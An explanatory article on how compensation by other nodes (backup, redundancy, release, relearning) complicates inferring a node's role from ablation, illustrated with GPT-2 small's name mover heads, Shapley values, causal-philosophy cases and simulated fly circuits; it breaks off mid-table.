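# How reliably ablation identifies what a node does when other nodes compensate

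## What does an ablation measure, and what does compensation change?

Ablation is the removal of one part of a system to learn what that part contributes. Neuroscientists do it to animals by silencing or destroying brain cells. Researchers who study artificial neural networks do it in software, by overwriting some of the numbers inside a network while it runs. If the network then gets worse at a task, that suggests the part was helping with the task. If little changes, that suggests the part contributed little. Both inferences can be wrong when other parts behave differently after the removal and make up for some of the loss, which researchers call compensation.

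An artificial neural network is a long calculation, often drawn as nodes joined by arrows. Each node takes numbers from other nodes, combines them using multipliers called weights, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so every run applies the same arithmetic to a new input. The values that the nodes take during a run are called activations. Here, "node" means anything a researcher can remove on its own: a neuron, a larger unit such as an attention head or a whole layer, a direction in the space of activations, or, in an animal, a brain cell.

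Language models are unusually open to causal experiments. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues observe in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that researchers know a model's causal structure down to single weights, can intervene on it as often as they like, and can read every value at once. Ablations are therefore easy to run and exact, and the difficulty lies mostly in deciding what to conclude from them.

### The parts of a transformer

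The language models in question are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through this stream, which does no processing itself.

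Two kinds of node add to the stream: attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head working at the last word gives each position so far a weight, gathers information in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the last word. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can delete one without changing the others in that layer. MLP neurons work at one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an MLP neuron as a pattern detector paired with a fixed vector. The more strongly the pattern is present in the stream, the more of that vector the neuron adds.

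After the last layer the model divides the stream by a measure of the stream's own size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies the result by a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are the logits, and the probabilities of the next token follow from them. With σ for the size of the stream and W for the matrix, and leaving out some fixed constants:

logits = (token vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × W / σ

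If σ is fixed, each node has its own term in this sum, and we can compute what the node adds to a given logit directly from its output. But removing a large term usually shrinks the stream, and σ with it, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining terms grow slightly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this rescaling accounts for a meaningful share of what looks like compensation.

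Studies often track the difference between two logits. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) use a standard test called indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and they measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

### What to put in a node's place

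Ablating a node means replacing its output with another value while the network runs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists the common choices. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the node's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the node's output on another input, either one drawn at random or one that differs from the original only in the relevant detail.

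Zero, mean and resampling ablation measure different counterfactuals. Zero ablation measures what the network would do if the node contributed nothing. Mean ablation measures what it would do if the node gave its average output regardless of the input. Resampling ablation measures what it would do if this one node had responded to a different input while the nodes before it responded to the real one.

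*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a node's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. For example, a head that added 100 to the stream on every input would carry no information about the input, but the later layers would have trained with that 100 in place, so zeroing it could do serious harm. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits this example to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and applies it. Replacing the outputs of the first layer's heads with their averages over 1,000 samples raised the model's mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The error doubled but stayed tiny, and the paper concludes that those outputs hardly depend on the input.

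*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value rather than a neutral one, though its main experiments use zero ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation because they delete what varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. With a well-chosen set of sentences, a researcher can remove the information about which name is which while preserving the general handling of grammar.

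Mean ablation and resampling also have problems. The mean may be a value that the node never takes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites a case where the joint activations of two neurons lie around a circle, so their average falls in the empty middle. A resampled value is one the node does take, but on a different input, and later layers process it as if it came from the current one. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the node carried. To measure how much spoofing matters, they searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a node's output. A constant carries no information about the input, so any damage another method does beyond that minimum must come from the replacement value. For the median node on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, most of the damage under the usual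 methods came from the replacement value. The minimum was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% under mean ablation and 17.7% under resampling.

The choice of replacement value can affect compensation, because later nodes respond to whatever value they receive. A response to zeros may not occur when the replacement is a plausible but wrong name.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose node A contributes 3 to an output of 5. A researcher removes A and freezes all the later nodes at their values in the intact network. The output falls to 2, so A's direct effect is 3. If the researcher instead lets the later nodes respond to the removal, they contribute 2 more than before and the output falls only to 4, so the total effect of removing A is 1. Compensation is the difference between the two effects, here 2, or two thirds of what A contributed.

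Someone who had run only the second experiment would rank A below a node that contributes 1.5 and that nothing compensates for.

McGrath and colleagues give the definitions in the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes. If Y is the output, z′ the replacement value for node Z, and m the values that all the other nodes had in the intact run, then

total effect = Y(do Z = z′) − Y

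direct effect = Y(do Z = z′, all others = m) − Y

Both are negative when the ablation does harm (−1 and −3 for node A), so it is simpler to give the size of the drop. Rushing and Nanda subtract the second signed value from the first to get self-repair, their name for compensation inside a trained model within a single run. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the right token, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they ablate the head, so self-repair is about 0.3.

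A node can be important even if its direct effect is small. In a transformer, only nodes at the position where the model makes its prediction can add to that prediction directly. Nodes at earlier positions can affect it only through attention heads. A head that finds the right name and passes it to a later head may have a direct effect of zero and a large total effect. McGrath and colleagues expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, because ablating a node removes its own contribution and may also break the nodes that depend on it. A total effect smaller than the direct effect is the usual sign of compensation.

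The measured compensation is a net figure. If the later nodes restore 3 but lose 1 because they depended on A, the net is 2, the same as in the simple case.

### Four things that get called compensation

Two nodes are redundant when they do the same job at the same time. In an example Mueller borrows from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle together, and either rock alone would have broken it. If Suzy's rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, but nothing has compensated, because Billy's rock does what it was going to do anyway. In a network, this happens when either of two nodes is enough to drive a third to its maximum. Mueller cautions that, as of 2024, nobody had shown a clean case of this in a large language model, where similar contributions tend to add up and so can still be detected one by one.

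A backup node has little effect on the network's output while the first node works, and more once that node is gone. Similarly, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, Billy's would have broken the bottle only if someone had stopped Suzy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a backup node dormant. In the extreme case, a dormant node has no effect on the intact network's output.

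Release, which people often mistake for backup, occurs when removing a node also removes another node's opposition to it. Rushing and Nanda describe an early node that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. Removing the early node also eliminates the later node's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of the x predicted by the direct effect. The 0.7x difference looks like repair, but no other node has taken over the early node's job. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call the opposing node a counterweight.

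Relearning changes the network's weights. This happens when an engineer trains a model further after removing a node, or when an animal's synapses adjust in the days after an injury. Redundancy, backup and release occur even when a model's weights are frozen, during the same run as the ablation.

A small worked example compares the first three. In each row, the intact output is 5, and B either substitutes for A or opposes it. For redundancy, A and B feed a later node that adds 3 if it receives either signal, and the rest of the network adds 2. For a backup, A adds 3, B adds 2 only when A is missing, and the rest adds 2. For release, A adds 3, B subtracts 2 only when A is present, and the rest adds 4.

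| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Backup | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Release | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Removing A alone gives an output of 4 for both the backup and the release, so that experiment cannot distinguish them. Relearning has no row because the output depends on when it is measured. It might be 2 just after the removal and 4 after retraining.

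Real networks can mix these. Gupta and colleagues keep the books with an identity:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the harm at the output, and D is the direct contribution that the ablation removed. R is the release of known opposing heads, B is the net change in all the other nodes, and N is the change due to final normalisation. For node A above, D is 3 and H is 1, so R, B and N must sum to 2. The identity holds however that 2 is split among them. B includes every change, helpful or harmful, outside the ablated and opposing heads, so it does not measure backup alone.

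### Needing a node and knowing what it computes

Even without compensation, an ablation shows at most that the output needs a node, not what the node computes. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* is a well-known demonstration. It treated a computer chip as if it were a brain, removing transistors one at a time to see whether the chip would still start various video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. It would be wrong to call these "Donkey Kong transistors", because they belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, that one game happens to need and another doesn't.

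A speaker recorded by Web of Stories makes a related point about brain damage by analogy with a radio. Removing a component may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the component's function was to suppress howling. The removal leaves a different system, in which each remaining part behaves differently because its surroundings have changed. When other nodes compensate for an ablation, the system has also changed, but it happens to produce nearly the same output as before.

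How much the output depends on a node doesn't show what the node computes. The output depends on the head that always adds 100, at least under zero ablation, even though that head computes nothing from the input. Node A might be the node that computes the right name, yet removing it lowers the output by only 1. *Thinking Sparks!* interprets a large drop under zero ablation suitably narrowly, as evidence only that a group of heads is necessary under complete removal.

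### Chains and loops

The computation described so far is feedforward, meaning that signals move from input to output and pass through each stage once. In recurrent computation, a result goes back to nodes that have already been used, or to the same weights, and they process it again. Brains do this a great deal, but an ordinary transformer doesn't do it while producing a single token.

The line between the two is less firm than it sounds. Suppose that a block of nodes f takes an input x together with its own previous result h, and runs three times from a starting value h₀:

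h₁ = f(x, h₀)

h₂ = f(x, h₁)

h₃ = f(x, h₂)

We can draw f once, with an arrow from its output back to its input, which makes a loop, or three times in a row, once for each line, which makes a chain in which every arrow points forward. The numbers are the same either way, and the only trace of the loop in the chain is that the three copies of f share their weights. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) calls the second drawing unrolling. Any loop that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled in the same way.

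They also warn that this doesn't make recurrence a mere detail. The loop needs only one physical block while the chain needs three, and a brain may not have room for the chain. A loop can also run longer on hard inputs. They describe an image classifier that keeps cycling until its confidence is high enough, so its unrolled chain varies in length from picture to picture.

Looped transformers are language models that apply the same block of layers several times in one run. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two of them in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. Huginn has two layers at the start, a core of four that ran 16 times in their tests, and two at the end, for a total of 68. Wang and Reid treat each application of a layer as a separate node. They had to adapt their software to do this because a standard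 recording tool discards, without warning, the values from every pass but the last.

Researchers who ablate part of a looped network therefore also need to specify which passes the ablation covers. A single attention head in Ouro corresponds to four nodes in the unrolled chain, one per pass, and a researcher can remove it on one pass or on all four. If the researcher removes it only on the first pass, the same head can compensate on the later three, just as any other later node can.

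## Why can ablating nodes one at a time fail to identify their roles?

A hypothetical network with three nodes shows the problem. Node A outputs 1. Node B is a backup that outputs 1 − A, so it outputs 0 when A is intact and 1 when A is ablated. Node C always outputs 0. The network outputs A + B.

In the intact network, node A supplies the whole result of 1. If a researcher removes A by setting its output to 0, node B's output rises from 0 to 1 and the result is still 1. Removing only B changes nothing because B was already outputting 0, and removing only node C changes nothing either. The result falls to 0 only when the researcher removes A and B together.

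Someone who only ablated each node on its own would get A and B wrong. A produces the whole result, but it appears to have no effect because B compensates when A is ablated. B also appears to have no effect, so this test can't distinguish B from C, which never contributes.

Freezing corrects the mistake about A. If the researcher holds B at 0 while removing A, the result falls to 0, so A's direct effect is 1. Freezing doesn't help identify B's role, because B's direct and total effects are both 0, the same as C's.

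### Backups that restore too little or too much

A backup need not restore exactly what was lost. Let B output r × (1 − A), where r is the share of A's contribution that B restores. The results are then:

| Removed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing C as well changes none of these numbers.

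When B restores 80% of A's contribution, removing A lowers the result by 0.2 instead of 1. A careful study would still detect that drop, but researchers often keep only the nodes whose effect passes some threshold. Mueller points out that this turns a graded measurement back into a yes or no. Researchers can then leave a node out of the explanation because compensation has shrunk its measured effect.

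If A produces the entire result of 1.0, and its backup B restores 120% of that when A is removed, then removing A raises the result to 1.2. A researcher would probably conclude, wrongly, that A was lowering the result, and an engineer might delete it as harmful.

B scores 0 in all three columns, regardless of its strength, because ablating it in the intact network removes an output of 0.

### Interactions

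Write D(M) for the drop in the result when a researcher removes the set of nodes M. The interaction of two nodes is the part of their joint effect that the single effects don't account for:

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

In the example, the interaction is 1 − (1 − r) − 0 = r. This equals the compensation, which is the difference between A's direct effect of 1 and its total effect of 1 − r.

For larger sets the subtraction continues. The interaction of three nodes is their joint effect minus the three single effects and the three pair interactions. Gong and colleagues use the general form, known as the Möbius transform. With |T| for the number of nodes in T,

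I(T) = sum over all subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × D(S)

D(M) = sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of M

These formulas are identities, so they hold for any network. Ablating nodes one at a time measures only the terms in which T has a single member. For A, B and C with r = 1, those terms are all 0, and the only nonzero term, I(A, B), is not measured.

Testing every pair may not be enough either. Suppose A has a second backup, which outputs 1 only if A and B both output 0. Removing any one or two of the three nodes leaves the result at 1, so every single-node effect and every pair interaction is 0. Only removing all three changes the result. The number of possible sets doubles with each node added. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10^43 sets.

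Gong and colleagues show how large these terms can get in GPT-2 small. On indirect object identification, the model's logit for the correct name is 2.57 higher than for the incorrect one. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, but ablating all three changes this margin by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

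### Why a dormant backup looks like an irrelevant node

Gong and colleagues proved that it can be impossible to tell B from C without removing A. They consider three facts about a node in the intact model: its output, its gradient (how much the result changes per small nudge to that output) and the effect of ablating it alone. All three can be the same for a backup and an irrelevant node, even though the backup matters once the primary node is gone. Any score computed from those facts must then be the same for both nodes.

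The example almost proves this. B and C both output 0, and ablating either has no effect, but their gradients differ because only nudging B changes the result. If the result is instead A + B + C, their gradients are the same and the numbers above don't change. This version is also closer to a transformer, where every head adds its output to the residual stream.

The proposition establishes that such cases exist, but not how often real backups are completely dormant. In GPT-2 small, the best intact-model score that Gong and colleagues tried separated the eight backup heads from the rest with a ROC-AUC of 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So those backups leave a weak trace in the intact model.

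Ablation results also depend on the inputs. If A output 0 on some prompt, B would output 1 there and an ordinary ablation would detect B. Mueller recommends using varied inputs and also forcing silent nodes to be active. In the A + B + C version, forcing either B or C to output 1 raises the sum to 2, although C never outputs anything by itself. This test therefore measures the effect a node's output would have if the network ever produced it.

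Ablating A first reveals the difference between B and C. Ablating B then lowers the result from 1 to 0, while ablating C still does nothing. Gong and colleagues proved that when a set of nodes is removed, the change in another node's effect equals the sum of all the interactions linking that node to the set. A researcher can therefore get the sum from a few runs without computing each term. Gong and colleagues used this fact to build a search method called conditional co-ablation.

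However, the researcher has to know which node to remove first. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to reveal the primary node and miss only the backup. This is right when the backup compensates partially, but when it compensates fully (r = 1), single ablations miss both nodes.

### Shapley values answer a different question

Another approach is to average over many combinations of ablations, as the Shapley value does. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. To compute it for a network, researchers remove the nodes one at a time in a random order until none are left, and credit each node with the drop in performance when it is removed. A node's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

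In half of the orders, A is removed before B. Removing A then doesn't lower performance, and removing B lowers it by 1. In the other half, B is removed first and the effects are swapped. So A and B get one half each, and C gets 0.

This method improves on single ablations in some ways, because A no longer looks idle and B no longer looks like C. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, list the method's advantages: interchangeable nodes get equal values, a node that never contributes gets 0, and the values add up to the intact network's performance.

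But A gets only half the credit, even though it produced all of the output in the intact run. B's half comes entirely from runs in which A was missing. For other values of r, A gets 1 − r/2 and B gets r/2. At r = 1.2, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6, so the backup gets more credit than the node that produced the output. These values are reasonable for measuring how much each part matters when parts may fail in any order, but they are misleading as an explanation of one particular run.

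Averaging the results differently wouldn't fix this. At r = 1, swapping A and B throughout the table above leaves every entry unchanged. So any quantity computed only from the results of ordinary ablations, even all eight, must be the same for A and B. To tell them apart, a researcher needs other evidence, such as the outputs of A and B recorded during the intact run, or the result of ablating A with B frozen.

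Recorded activity also needs careful interpretation. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) argue that a node's activity may not reflect its contribution, because later parts of the network transform its signal.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers of causation have debated cases with this structure for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes David Lewis's 1973 theory as the best-known counterfactual theory. For Lewis, one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and a cause is anything linked to its effect by a chain of such dependences. Ablating a single node tests for dependence. The result in the example doesn't depend on A, so from that test alone we would conclude that A didn't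 cause it.

Philosophers call the backup pattern preemption and redundancy overdetermination. We can turn the example into overdetermination by having A and B both output 1 and taking the larger output as the result. Ablation then has the same effects as when r = 1, leaving the result at 1 if we ablate either node alone and reducing it to 0 if we ablate both. Freezing distinguishes the two cases, because A has a direct effect of 1 in preemption, while both nodes have direct effects of 0 in overdetermination.

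Lewis's chains of dependence handle some cases of preemption. Suppose A's signal reaches the result through a relay, and B is a backup that activates only when A is silent. Cutting the relay leaves A active and B silent, so the result falls to 0. The result therefore depends on the relay, and the relay depends on A, which makes A a cause. But if B instead activates when the relay is silent, cutting the relay triggers B, and the result no longer depends on the relay. Doubts about preemption eventually led Lewis to revise his theory radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

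Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an event as a cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome depends on the event when we set certain other variables to chosen values. Those settings must not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome, and the cause must include nothing unnecessary. If we set B to 0, the result depends on A, so A is a cause.

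They apply this to the story of Suzy and Billy, in which Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two throws are symmetrical and both count as causes. To identify Suzy's throw alone as the cause, they have to add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. The ablation table has the same limitation because it records only final results, in which A and B are symmetrical.

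A later version of the definition, used in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), allows only freezing. Freezing is enough for A and B, but not for overdetermination, where either of two causes would produce the effect alone. Halpern and Pearl give the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest, where one match would burn it all. If the second match is frozen at its actual value, lit, the forest burns whatever happens to the first. The fire depends on the first match only if we suppose, contrary to fact, that the second was never lit, which in a network amounts to a joint ablation.

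Philosophers still dispute the details of preemption and overdetermination. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate a principle that any theory of causation should meet. In ablation studies, freezing can expose a node that preempts its backup, but finding nodes that overdetermine the result requires searching over sets of nodes. Mueller thinks this search is harder because there may be no known node to start from.

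He also describes a related way that ablation can miss a node's role. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, a node can affect the next node without affecting the final output.

Mueller found an instance of this problem in how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis had identified a direction in activation space that promotes the next number, but had found no nodes feeding into it. He repeated the search, measuring the strength of that direction instead of the model's output, and found earlier nodes that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Measuring other nodes would also help with A and B, because a researcher who removed A would see B jump from 0 to 1 while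 C stayed the same.

### Interactions inside activation patching scores

So far, removing a node has meant setting it to 0. Many studies instead use activation patching, which is resample ablation with a deliberately altered prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that activation patching scores include interactions between nodes even when the researcher patches only one node.

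To see how, suppose the original prompt contains the information the task needs, and A and B behave as before. On the altered prompt the information is missing, so A and B both output 0. A researcher can patch A in two directions:

- Noising runs the original prompt and gives A its value from the altered one, 0. B makes up the loss and the result stays at 1, so the effect is 0.
- Denoising runs the altered prompt and gives A its value from the original one, 1. B stays at 0 and the result rises from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1.

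The same node and the same two prompts give an effect of 0 or 1, depending on the direction. The difference is the interaction between the node and everything that bypasses it:

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

In the example INT is −1. In general, let Y(p, m) be the output when the network runs on prompt p with the node's output set to m. If a is the original prompt, a′ the altered one, and M(a) and M(a′) the node's natural outputs on them, then

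INT = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′, M(a′))

Noising is usually the default, so most published scores include this term. When a researcher patches several nodes at once, the score also includes the interactions among those nodes, given by the same sum over subsets as before.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that the size of INT is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the node, how far it moves the rest of the network's signal, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later layers just add the two changes together, INT is 0.

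Their measurements fit this. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising and compared the rankings. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when they swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the altered prompt contained three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the three-name prompts fell to 0.15.

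They also tested small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, which serve as benchmarks because the right answer is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was practically zero throughout. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without having to deal with interactions.

The clearest case in GPT-2 small is head 9 in layer 9, a name mover. It had the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.575, but its INT of −2.281 left it with a noising effect of only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Four backup heads that behave like name movers fell from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising.

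Denoising can also understate a node's importance. Nine heads that help the model notice a repeated name ranked between 2 and 26 under noising and between 19 and 139 under denoising. The altered prompt had no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone gave the later heads little useful input. These heads need others to be active at the same time, and their INT is positive.

Even ablating many heads together can give a strange result. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is ablated, they shift the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

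But a negative INT doesn't identify a backup for any particular node. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated, with an interaction of at most 0.02. In contrast, ablating the name movers raised the noising effect of head 2 in layer 10 from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT had been close to 0. Head 2 in layer 11 went from hurting performance by 0.36 to improving it by 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could discover this only by ablating groups of heads, and they knew which groups to try because earlier researchers had already mapped the circuit by hand.

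### Testing many combinations in a small network

Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. With only 19 neurons, it was small enough to test thoroughly. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They removed neurons and connections one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal. The weights stayed fixed throughout.

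Removing neuron 0 on its own did almost no harm, even though this also removed the neuron's connection to itself. Cutting only that connection, one of the neuron's eleven, did more harm than removing the whole neuron and was the most damaging single cut in the network.

Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes too active and the player freezes. Cutting the connection from −4 is harmless by itself, but it restores normal play if the loop is already cut. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which a second lesion undoes the damage of a first, the Sprague effect.

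In idealised numbers, cutting the loop causes a loss of 1, while cutting the input or cutting both causes no loss. The interaction is therefore −1, the opposite of the backup's. (Fakhar and Hilgetag use the reverse sign, so redundant pairs are negative in their paper and this pair is positive.) The Shapley values are one half for the loop and minus one half for the input. The measured values had the same signs, although the input connection had seemed almost unimportant in single lesions.

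A single ablation can also overstate a component's role. For example, ablating the loop alone makes it seem central to the network's ability to play, but it actually cancels an unhelpful input.

To look for support, Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The changes were largest for the neurons whose single lesions hurt performance most, but they did not match the neurons' Shapley values. So an independent measurement can agree with single lesions and make researchers more confident in a misleading ranking.

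The Shapley ranking is also open to question. It put neuron 0 first among the neurons, which Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute to the loop. But removing the neuron always removes both the loop and the harmful input, so the loop's importance doesn't obviously explain the neuron's. They acknowledge that a Shapley value doesn't show what a node computes, and they had to examine the wiring and the activity to learn that.

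### Simulated fly circuits

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar et al., 2026) sorts neurons into four classes, using simulations built from wiring diagrams of the fly nervous system. A critical neuron is necessary by itself. Synergistic neurons can be removed one at a time but are required jointly. Inert neurons make no difference, and dispensable neurons may contribute something the task doesn't need. In the three-node example, A and B would both be synergistic and C would be inert. The classes therefore distinguish B from C, but they don't show which of A and B does the work and which is the backup.

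Mahdavi and colleagues ran their main test on a published simulation of walking with 4,604 neurons. Its makers had already reduced it to a circuit of 148: one stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three neurons in between, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Mahdavi and colleagues scored each version by how much of the walking rhythm it lost, with 0 for no loss. The 148-neuron circuit lost 0.017 on average and passed in all 32 test runs. All three intermediate neurons are critical in this circuit, because removing any one of them raised the loss to 0.912 and made every run fail.

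Adding a fourth neuron, number 86, to the circuit cut the loss from 0.017 to 0.0004. In the resulting circuit of 149 neurons, removing neuron 1167 raises the loss to 0.078, and removing both 86 and 1167 raises it to 0.912. The interaction is therefore about 0.82, which is the pattern of A and B with an incomplete backup. Neuron 1167 is indispensable in the circuit without 86, but adding 86 makes it nearly dispensable.

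Anatomy poorly predicted which neurons could substitute for others. Each of the three critical neurons has a partner of the same type on the other side of the body, but none of these partners could replace it. Neuron 86 could perform most of neuron 1167's function, even though the two are of different types.

Several of Mahdavi and colleagues' results were negative. They tested 24 random pairs elsewhere in the walking model and found interactions of exactly zero, so random sampling is a very inefficient way to find the few pairs that matter. In a model of 2,488 nerve cord neurons, their search for a small sufficient circuit did no better than random deletion. The loss from removing 276 neurons was 0.490 with the search and 0.502 with random deletion. Pair interactions in that model were no stronger than in a randomly rewired copy. The team attributed this to the model, in which every neuron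 was excitatory.

They then used a wiring diagram of the whole central nervous system, with 176,422 neurons and realistic inhibition. Interactions were stronger than in the rewired copy but still negligible, at around 10^−8 compared with the losses of interest, which are 0.1 to 0.5. This is weak evidence that no pairs interact strongly, because they sampled only 80 of more than ten billion pairs.

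The sizes of the interactions in the walking circuit also need checking. Mahdavi and colleagues report −0.89 for neurons 277 and 617, because losing either one already destroys the rhythm. By their own loss figures, the other two pairs among the three critical neurons should have about the same value, but they report only −0.06 to −0.10. The smaller values would make sense if neuron 86 was still present and compensating for neuron 1167. The researchers say that an earlier version of their calculation had a sign error and that others should reproduce the magnitudes before relying on them.

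## How much do language models compensate for a removed component?

Compensation ranges from almost none to nearly complete, depending on the node, the task and even the prompt. The best-known measurements date from 2022 to 2024 and come from models that are small by current standards. One 2026 study measured the earliest known case again in more detail, and another looked for backups in four models and found almost none.

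### The heads that write the name

The earliest case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it performs indirect object identification, the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. Across 100,000 such sentences, generated from 15 templates and 100 first names, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time and gave it a logit 3.56 higher on average than the other name's.

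Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced its output with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that didn't pass through another head. This is close to measuring the head's direct effect, except that the MLPs could still respond to the change. Three heads stood out for pushing the output towards the correct name. From the last word, these heads gave that name an average attention weight of 0.59 and copied it to the output. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. To check that name movers copy names in general, they passed other names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

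Other heads determine which name the name movers copy. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and four "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the last word, where it steers the name movers' attention away from "John". Two "negative name movers" lower the score of whatever name they attend to. The full circuit has 26 heads, including the backups described below and a few more heads that help detect the repetition.

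To check for missed copies of the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, using mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names. The three heads had the largest positive direct effects in the model, yet the margin between the two names fell by only 5%. The researchers then measured direct effects again without the name movers and found other heads now pushing the output towards "Mary". They added eight of these to the circuit as "backup name movers".

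Wang and colleagues say they chose the eight heads arbitrarily, by taking those that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%. Only four behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two attended mainly to "John".

Comparing the circuit only with the intact model would not have revealed that the backups were missing. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers. With every head outside it ablated, it came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. The smaller circuit fell short only when they removed further heads from both the circuit and the full model, because the model then kept its margin much better than the circuit did.

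The researchers searched for the sets of heads whose removal would most separate the 26-head circuit from the full model, and found some that left the two 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original margin. The full model therefore responds to some ablations in ways that even the 26 heads can't reproduce.

### Where the lost contribution comes back

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 using zero ablation, four random seeds and 96 sentences from a single template. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. This drop is about twice what Wang and colleagues found, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the sentences and replacement values differ.

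Gong and colleagues also measured each head group's direct contribution to the margin before and after the removal. The row for everything else, which covers the MLPs and the original token vectors, is the margin minus the heads' direct contributions.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
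| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
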